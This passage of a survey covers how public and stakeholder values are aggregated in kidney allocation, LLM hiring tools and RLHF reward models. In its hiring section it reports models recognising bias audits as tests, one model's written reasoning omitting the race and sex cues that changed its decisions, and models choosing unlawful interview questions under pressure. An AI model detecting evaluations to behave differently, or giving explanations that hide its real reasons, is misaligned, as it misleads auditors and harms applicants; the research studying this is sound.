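Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that were hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type was almost as likely to get a kidney as before, but one with type O blood became much less likely to get one. The participants had judged patients by age, drinking and cancer, but blood type determined which patients those judgements affected.

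With one set of scores, the first profile also beats the third in every tie, although some participants chose the third, a heavy drinker. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, fitted a distribution of feature weights to the same answers. Each new pair in the pool gets a randomly drawn set of weights, which the algorithm uses to rank possible recipients of that pair's donated kidney. This resembles random dictatorship and gives minority views some influence. In simulation, matched patients ranked higher on average in these orderings, with no loss of transplants. The higher ranking was almost guaranteed, because the test used the same orderings that the algorithm was designed to satisfy.

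### Asking the same question ten times

Both versions assume that a person's answer reveals a settled value. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed answers from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each session had 60 scenarios, including six that appeared every time with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

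When nearly everyone agreed about a case, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial cases, answers changed around 10 to 18% of the time according to the paper's summary, though the paper's averages for individual cases range from 10 to 14%. People's consistency varied widely, and some chose each patient about equally often. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

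Close calls seem to explain people's changing answers better than carelessness does. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each patient feature, then used those weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores were, the more often that person's answer changed. Participants in the second study don't seem to have been careless, since they had to confirm each choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual view.

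Some of these people may have had no preference. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people could answer questions about which patient should get a kidney by choosing to flip a coin, and they did so 30% of the time. Another 60 people had to pick a patient, and 83% of their answers favoured the more popular one. Among those allowed to flip a coin, the figure was 89% if the coin flips are ignored and 77% if each counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither method matches the 83% from people who had to pick, so researchers cannot correct a survey without a coin-flip option by assuming that undecided people chose at random.

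Close calls are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some surveys save time by using earlier answers to choose questions that are likely to be close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose views changed partway through. If the change was drastic and the patients had many features, these adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes worse. The adaptive questions still helped when answers were only slightly noisy.

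### What instability does to an average

Boerstler and colleagues also compared statistical models fitted to different sessions. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of the same person each used one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even for an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from single sessions agreed only 88% of the time. The result still suggests that people's rules shift, but less than the small gap between 80% and 74% implies.

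Instability matters less for a population average than for any one person, provided that it affects both sides equally. In one controversial case, patient A would gain ten years of life and patient B twenty, but A had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. A received 52.9% of the choices, and participants gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. Let $s$ be the share of people who usually choose A, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be how often the supporters of each patient give their usual answer. The share of answers for A is then

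$$s\,q_A + (1-s)(1-q_B)$$

If both groups are 86.4% reliable, $s$ comes to 54%. The noise pulls the result towards an even split without changing the winner. The outcome of the exchange depended mostly on the order of the scores, so noise of this kind would do little harm there.

The same published figures also fit a population in which 52% of people usually choose B, if A's supporters give their usual answer 91% of the time and B's supporters 82%. The majority then loses because its members depart from their usual answer more often. Averaging also doesn't help when something shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, such as a news story about a drunk driver, or when a tool is meant to follow one doctor's values.

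Repeating the questions can separate people who waver from people who firmly disagree, and a developer could then count each person's usual answer once. Boerstler and colleagues think 80 to 90% stability is good enough for many purposes, but that nobody should base kidney allocation policy on surveys without checking whether people's answers change. Checking takes a lot of effort, though. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the second study answered all 600 questions, and those who finished may be unusually patient or sure of their views.

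### Rules that a score cannot express

A person whose judgments never change can still reason in ways that a simple model doesn't capture. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how a hospital should allocate kidneys, and asked them to explain their choices between pairs of patients.

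Most models in this field are linear. Like those in the food project, they add up weighted features. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise changed a feature before weighing it. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. A linear model cannot represent this, since it gives the second child as much weight as the first. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it passed about five years, having learned that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

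How much a feature mattered could also depend on the rest of the case. Two people thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

One interviewee put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Dina would gain 10 years and has two dependents, Eli would gain 14 and has one, and Finn would gain 18 and has none. This rule picks Dina over Eli and Eli over Finn, because the years are close in both pairs and dependents decide. But it picks Finn over Dina, because he would gain eight more years than she would. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices, even a nonlinear one.

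The interviewee might agree that the circle is a flaw in the rule if somebody pointed it out. There are several ways to remove it, though, and each gives the kidney to a different patient. A model fitted to the answers removes it in one of these ways without the interviewee choosing which, so it may not improve on the person's rule.

More flexible models can handle thresholds, and Boerstler and colleagues fitted some to individual participants with about 90% accuracy. These models are harder to explain to a patient who was not chosen for a kidney, and accurate predictions don't show that a model reaches its answers for the same reasons people do. One interviewee had this worry about AI systems in general: "They don't have my thought process."

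Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds mid-interview about whether a feature was relevant, and six were unsure of their decisions. Two reversed their view on dependents when asked to give reasons. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys and holding citizens' assemblies, where selected members of the public deliberate until they can agree on a policy. Discussion would bring out the rules people use and let them ask for facts, such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. It would not make them agree, though, as the interviewees split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on the two comparisons they all saw, even after explaining their reasons.

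### When the public may be unjust

All these repairs aim at a more accurate record of what people think. A different objection applies even if the record is perfect:

1. When people decide who should get a kidney, some of them count heavy drinking or a criminal record against a patient.
2. A model that faithfully learns from their decisions will count these things too.
3. People can be wrong about whether it is fair to count them.

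It follows that a model's agreement with public opinion does not establish that its decisions are fair.

The first premise is well supported for drinking. Among 30-year-olds with no other health problems, drinking reduced a patient's score from 1 to 0.103. The evidence on criminal records is weaker, since only nine answers in the survey of 100 people named them as something to consider. Freedman and colleagues suspect that more people would have agreed to consider them if asked directly, and some interviewees wanted to count serious violent crimes.

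The second premise describes the purpose of such a model, and the simulation results support it. The two profiles of 70-year-old heavy drinkers got fewer transplants than under the standard algorithm.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. One objection, that "fair" just means whatever the public agrees on when sharing out a public resource, implies that no majority could treat a patient unfairly, however prejudiced it was. Few people would accept that. A more plausible objection, that nobody has the authority to overrule the public, is about who should decide, and a legitimate decision can still be unfair. The premise also doesn't depend on an outside standard of fairness, because people reject some of their own judgements. Freedman and colleagues note that human choices often show racial and gender bias that the same people consider improper.

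The argument does not show that counting drinking is unfair. Some interviewees wanted to count it because they thought past drinking predicts whether a patient will look after the new kidney, a prediction doctors can check against medical records. Others thought that people who ignored warnings deserve less help. A defender of that view could say that a patient who fell ill through bad luck has a stronger claim than one who took a known risk. But addiction is often not much of a choice, and several interviewees would rather ask whether the patient had been treated for it. Asking people to choose between two patient profiles does not reveal which reason they had, because both reasons lead to the same answer.

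### Filters, reflection and limits

One reply to the objection is to keep suspect features out of the survey. Freedman and colleagues used only attributes that more people thought a policy should consider than thought it should not, and most people did not think race was acceptable. Leaving race out keeps the model from using it directly, though proxies can still let bias in. But because this filter is based on public opinion, it cannot catch a prejudice that most people are happy to state openly. A criminal record passed the filter by nine answers to four, and missed the final survey only because the researchers kept the three most popular categories.

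Asking people for reflective judgements also gives them a chance to notice a bias and drop it. Some interviewees worried, for example, that counting a criminal record would add to the unfairness already in the justice system. But reflection doesn't guarantee a particular result. One interviewee who had thought about past behaviour concluded that it should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned.

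Medical ethics and law can instead set limits within which public opinion decides. For instance, they may forbid any penalty for a criminal record but let the public weigh waiting time against years of life gained. Laws and professional codes have been unjust too, so these limits don't guarantee fairness either. But laws and codes come with published reasons, and patients can challenge them in court or campaign to change them, which is much harder to do with a weight inferred from strangers' answers.

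### How the US transplant network set out to choose weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States, has tried to combine legal limits with a survey. It currently sorts kidney patients into classes, and nobody in a lower class can move ahead of anyone in a higher one. Under a plan called continuous distribution, each patient would get a single score:

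$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ rates the patient on attribute $k$, usually from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. Weimer, a political scientist who has written about the plan, lists five goals behind the attributes: save the sickest patients, improve survival after transplant, help people who are hard to match, give extra access to groups such as children and past living donors, and place organs efficiently.

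In early 2022 the network asked people connected with transplantation how much each attribute should count. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared pairs of patients who differed in only two attributes. In one pair, for example, one patient was in urgent medical need and the other had waited more than ten years. Participants rated how much more important one attribute was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9. Someone might rate urgency three times as important as waiting time and six times as important as being near the donor hospital, and waiting time twice as important as nearness. Their weights would then be in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 67, 22 and 11 points out of 100. Overall, participants gave urgency the most weight and nearness the least.

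Committees set the ratings $r_k$, which can matter as much as the weights. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) gives the proposed scales. The rating for waiting time would rise evenly to 100% at ten years, and the rating for nearness would be 100% within 50 nautical miles but only 25% at 500. With the invented weights above, a non-urgent patient nearby who has waited five years gets 11 + 11 = 22 points. Another non-urgent patient, who has waited eight years but is 500 nautical miles away, gets 18 + 3 = 21 and comes second. If the committee had set the rating at that distance to 85%, the second patient would get 27 points and come first, with no change in anyone's values.

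The network's exercise differs from the kidney exchange survey mainly in who took part and what they could say. Hospital transplant professionals made up 65% of participants, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%, or about four people. Larkin warns that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". The report also includes results that weight all six groups equally, but this gives each of those four people about 65 times the influence of a hospital professional.

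Every attribute had to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act and the Final Rule, a federal regulation, and the list included neither drinking nor criminal records. One participant said they would want to know whether a patient's behaviour had contributed to the urgency, but the exercise could not take this into account. It still left some room for ideas about what people deserve. Past living donors get priority, and one commenter called such a donor the "most deserving of all on the waiting list."

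The results were not binding. Larkin and White say that the committees used the weights as a starting point for simulations, alongside their own priorities and the law. Later work relied more on simulated outcomes. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers ran 50,000 policies and highlighted four that balanced the goals differently. With these simulations, a committee can see how a set of weights would affect patients before choosing it, which people can't see when they compare pairs of attributes. The committee still has to decide which outcomes to count and which balance is best.

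No kidney patient has yet received an organ under the new score. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered a pause in new work on continuous distribution from July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). It wanted the network to deal first with organs that go to patients out of order on the list. One member of the kidney committee was disappointed and thought the two efforts could continue side by side. The kidney project was still paused in November, according to meeting minutes (OPTN, 2025), and in May 2026 HRSA's project page listed the policy proposal, board approval and implementation as steps to come. Lungs are further along, and the February 2026 agenda of the network's executive committee included putting an emergency continuous distribution policy for them into effect (OPTN, 2026).

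## Hiring tools, where the user and the person judged differ

The US transplant network sets one policy for all its patients, but in hiring every employer sets its own. A recruiter tells the software what to look for, and rejected applicants never see the instructions. Developers mostly try to make language models do what their users ask, which protects applicants only as far as the recruiter is fair. Suppose a recruiter believes that mothers make unreliable employees and asks the tool to prefer candidates "without career breaks". A model that follows this instruction carries out the prejudice, even though the recruiter never mentioned women.

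Applicants and employers also tend to mean different things by fair hiring. In *Shifting Paradigms*, Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues (2025) describe both views, drawing on earlier research and their own empirical work. Applicants want the outcome to reflect their skills and effort, and the process to assess only what the job requires, treat everyone alike and give them a chance to show what they can do. HR staff and companies want the most capable candidate, and weigh diversity against the company's existing culture. Applicants and employers can agree on a strong candidate with a conventional career, but they can easily disagree about a capable candidate who doesn't resemble the current staff.

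### How an employer's values enter the ranking

Older screening software filters CVs by keywords. *BAD* (2023) points out that recruiters choose the keywords, so their unconscious biases can become part of the filter. It says this may disadvantage applicants who, for example, took time off for child care or went to less prestigious universities.

An employer can screen candidates with a language model just by writing a prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told models to act as an HR manager, showed them a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. *Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* (2024) describes a system in which the model grades and summarises each CV by the employer's criteria, and then a person or another model picks from the results. An employer can also add examples of CVs it considers good or bad,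 and the model will look for whatever the good ones have in common.

Other tools compare the text of each CV with the text of the job description. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tool ranks CVs by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

If the job description's embedding were (3, 4) and a CV's were (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain far more numbers, and it is hard to tell what each one represents. An employer that describes its ideal candidate in words its current staff typically use may raise the scores of applicants who write like them.

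A third route is through past decisions. Puttick and colleagues built a prototype that compares each new applicant with earlier ones:

$$S(X,Y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $s_i$ measures how alike two applicants are on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight, which the researchers based on a survey of the company's HR staff. The system retrieves about ten similar past applicants and combines the decisions on them, giving more influence to the more similar applicants.

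Suppose the weights are 0.5 for skills, 0.2 for experience and 0.3 for unbroken employment, and the system retrieves only two past applicants. A woman applies after two years away from work to care for a child. Her similarity to a past applicant with the same gap, whom the company rejected, is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.91. Her similarity to one without a gap, whom the company shortlisted, is (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.68. The system therefore rejects her. If the company ignored career gaps and weighted skills at 0.7 and experience at 0.3, the similarities would be 0.87 and 0.97, and the system would shortlist her.

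Puttick and colleagues leave protected features out of the data and flag unusual applicants for a closer look. They acknowledge that the past decisions may have been unfair, and that features HR staff rated highly, such as university and district, can stand in for protected ones.

### Identical CVs under different names

Researchers test whether a model treats groups differently by giving it the same CV under different names, a method borrowed from field experiments on human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers sent out more than 83,000 applications. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names.

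In a 2024 study at the University of Washington, three language models that ranked CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Later models behave differently, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with white-associated names 2.1 points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct the older biases created the newer ones, but they did not test this. They consider bias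 in either direction unfair.

The gaps may have shrunk further. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants, accepted or refused them, or ranked them in groups of four. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points. The order of the CVs mattered at least as much as race, since the first candidate in a list gained about a tenth of a place.

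Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can identify obvious audits. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time, and in open-ended answers they identified 89% of such requests as tests of bias. A company that runs only this kind of audit will learn very little. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality. The models seldom identified these requests as tests, and the researchers still found no clear gap.

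Equal interview rates don't guarantee equal treatment later. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs, with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with terms such as "technical lead" and women with terms such as "people manager". They then ran a follow-up on 300 CVs with identical wording. A male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models were assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were assigned the role of a senior HR expert.

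### When realistic details bring bias back

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, but real employers usually include more detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of adding such detail. Every prompt carried one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, these instructions worked, and the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

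All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and where sex made a difference, the models favoured women. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description changed little. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and its explanations never mentioned either.

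In these tests, the recruiter's stated values were fair, but the models failed to follow them. A hiring tool can therefore harm applicants by departing from a fair recruiter's values, as well as by following a prejudiced recruiter's.

Karvonen and Marks corrected the second problem inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They compared the average activations for texts about white and Black people and used the difference, after rescaling, as a "race direction" $u$. While the model reads a CV, their method changes each activation $v$ to

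$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If white candidates average 4 and Black candidates 2, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3 and no longer differ along that direction. The method treats sex in the same way.

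On four open models, the correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below one. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was an alumni network. It lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The approach is promising because it doesn't depend on the recruiter's prompt, although the researchers did not test it against a recruiter who wanted to discriminate. It also requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model lack. And it would not help the woman with the career break if the recruiter had asked the tool to count breaks against people.

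### Recruiters who follow the tool

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final choice, partly so that someone can catch the tool's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard on 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias. At the moderate level, the bias either matched what they had measured in real models or ran in the opposite direction.

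For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, the table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often people picked more white candidates than others.

| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
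| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed the advice almost exactly, whichever way it was biased. When the bias was severe, even many of those who called the recommendations poor followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but this result was less certain.

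The experiment probably overstates how easily a biased tool could get a worse candidate hired. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and each participant saw too few cases to notice a pattern. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. But recruiters also face many near-ties, and a tool that breaks thousands of them in the same direction can exclude a group without any single decision looking wrong.

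### What employers and employees want from a model

The conflict between applicants and recruiters would matter less if they wanted the same things from a job-matching model. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 American workers to choose the better of two hypothetical models, twenty times each. Participants saw ten applicants' race and expertise, whether each applicant had been hired, and what each model had predicted. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each person valued seven metrics, then sorted people into five clusters.

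| Cluster | People | Gave most weight to | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | predicting "not hired" for people who were not hired | 55% |
| B | 368 | being right when predicting "hired" | 51% |
| C | 41 | equal opportunity, and selecting highly qualified people | 56% |
| D | 29 | nothing clearly | 48% |
| E | 22 | equal selection rates for Black and white applicants | 36% |
| All | 837 | | 53% |

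Participants in the two large clusters, 89% of the sample, showed no particular interest in the fairness metrics. The measures they cared about compare predictions with past hiring decisions, so a model that scored perfectly on them would repeat those decisions.

Work role made little difference. Employees were overrepresented in cluster E, but only by 14 people to eight, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance more than one time in ten. However, the study is weak evidence that recruiters and applicants agree, because nobody had to judge the models as a rejected applicant. The sample was also 89% white and two-thirds male, and about 95% said they had developed a machine-learning model, which is not typical of American workers.

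### The four-fifths rule

The law forbids some choices regardless of what users and applicants want. In the United States, an employer may not reject someone because of race or sex, and a neutral-looking criterion can also be illegal if it excludes one group disproportionately and the job doesn't justify it. Lawyers call this second kind of discrimination disparate impact. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting it, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The calculation is the same as for the demographic parity ratio.

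Suppose 120 white and 80 Black people apply, and the tool advances 60 of the white applicants (50%) and 24 of the Black applicants (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The tool would have to advance 32 Black applicants to reach it. But US law bans employers from using different cut-off scores by race on employment tests, so the usual remedy is to change the criteria for everyone.

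The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If a tool advances 62% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.81 and the tool passes, even though the 12-point gap is slightly larger than the one Mistral Small developed with Meta's details. If it advances 10% and 7%, the gap is only 3 points, but the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails.

A tool can also pass while the whole hiring process fails. Suppose 400 people apply from each of two groups, and the tool advances 200 from the first group and 170 from the second, a ratio of 0.85. A recruiter then interviews 100 of the 200 and 72 of the 170, again a ratio of about 0.85. Overall, 25% of the first group and 18% of the second get an interview, a ratio of 0.72. The vendor and the recruiter could each show a passing figure for their own step.

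The rule is only a first check. An employer that fails it can still defend a criterion the job requires, and passing doesn't excuse a recruiter who deliberately rejects someone for being Black.

### Who answers for the tool

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing who is responsible when employers use a vendor's screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which Workday disputes. The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.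 Mobley wants the court to hold Workday liable as the employers' "agent" rather than as his own employer, according to Law and the Workplace (2025).

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for wider class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

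The federal government has retreated from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on AI. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips expected federal agencies to bring few or no new disparate-impact cases, but states and private plaintiffs to bring more. The order did not repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue. Some states have also added rules. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

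The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring tools before anyone has to sue. It classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor the system and tell applicants it is in use. Rejected applicants can ask what part the system played. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. It includes a warning to overseers about relying too much on a system's output, but this may not be enough, since many people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed advice they considered poor. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

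### Leaving fairness to the law

One could argue that developers should make their tools obey the law instead of collecting opinions about fair hiring. Employers and applicants both have a stake in the outcome, and applicants competing for the same job may each favour the criterion that suits their own CV. Recruiters can ignore a survey, but the law binds even employers who don't share its values. A common legal minimum is also practical for a vendor like Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

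But the law covers only some kinds of unfairness. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening CVs can favour applicants who express trust in AI over equally qualified ones who don't. Neither trust in AI nor a CV's place in the list is a protected feature. Applicants who want to be judged only on what the job requires would object to the use of either. Legal protection also varies by place and government, as the deleted guidance shows.

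Telling a model to obey the law does not guarantee that it will. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models choose interview questions from a bank of 200, some of which US law bars employers from asking. In about 100,000 trials, the models mostly avoided unlawful questions when the context applied little pressure, but chose many more as the pressure rose. Explicitly instructing them to comply with the law reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

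The law is therefore better suited to setting limits than to defining fairness. It should decide which features no recruiter may act on, and a tool should refuse instructions to use those features. Within those limits, employers can reasonably choose what a job requires, and applicants' views are most useful on matters the law mostly leaves open, such as career gaps or a chance to correct a misread CV. But the limits do little to protect applicants who cannot find out whether a tool scored them, and Workday says most of the 15,000 have failed to show that one did. Records of who was scored, and by which criteria, would help rejected applicants more than another fairness metric.

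## Training one chatbot on the values of many people

Many tools that read CVs are general chatbots with an employer's instructions added. The developer has already trained the chatbot on the judgements of people who compared its answers on all kinds of subjects. These raters disagree, but the developer usually trains one model for everybody, so some raters get a chatbot that follows other people's idea of a good answer.

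### From ratings to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the developer first trains a language model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

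The reward model uses the pairwise choice formula from the loan example. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Fitting means finding the scores that minimise

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns a gap in scores into the probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer.

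Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If the reward model scores A higher than B by $d$, the average loss is $-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log(1-\sigma(d))$. This is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The reward model then correctly predicts that 70% of raters choose A. But a chatbot that only maximises reward gives answer A every time, and it would do the same if the raters had split 51 to 49.

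In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, partly to stop the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its answers have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the trained one gives A 70% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 84% at $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. The minority's share of the answers therefore depends on $\beta$, which developers choose for other reasons. Even at $\beta = 1$, the chatbot gives B to users at random, whether or not they prefer it.

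Many people are in a minority on something. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user can be outvoted on formality, detail and style at once. If users split 70 to 30 on each of these independently, only 34% would be in the majority on all three.

### A vote that nobody called

Raters often disagree for reasons that the reward model has no record of, such as their income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that, when it is present, fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count:

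$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

This is the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to each answer in the set $\mathcal{A}$, averaged over the set. The food donation project deliberately chose what is in effect the same rule, but here it follows from the statistics. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so it describes real systems only approximately.

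As in the food project's votes, a minority's favourite can win when there are three or more options, and removing one option can change the winner, so whoever chooses the answers that raters compare has some influence over the result. Raters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its raters have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but the reward model is trained on comparisons, which record that 80% prefer the answer without the grant and not how much the answer matters to each student. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that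 no fixed procedure can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. If the raters' differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people judge the answer differently. The researchers tested the model on a dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, without including the raters' instructions in its input. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 77% or more when all raters had the same instructions. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model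 scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Ranking by the low end reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer could use this method to detect a dispute over the Pell Grant, but not to learn that it is between rich and poor.

### Choosing whose labels count

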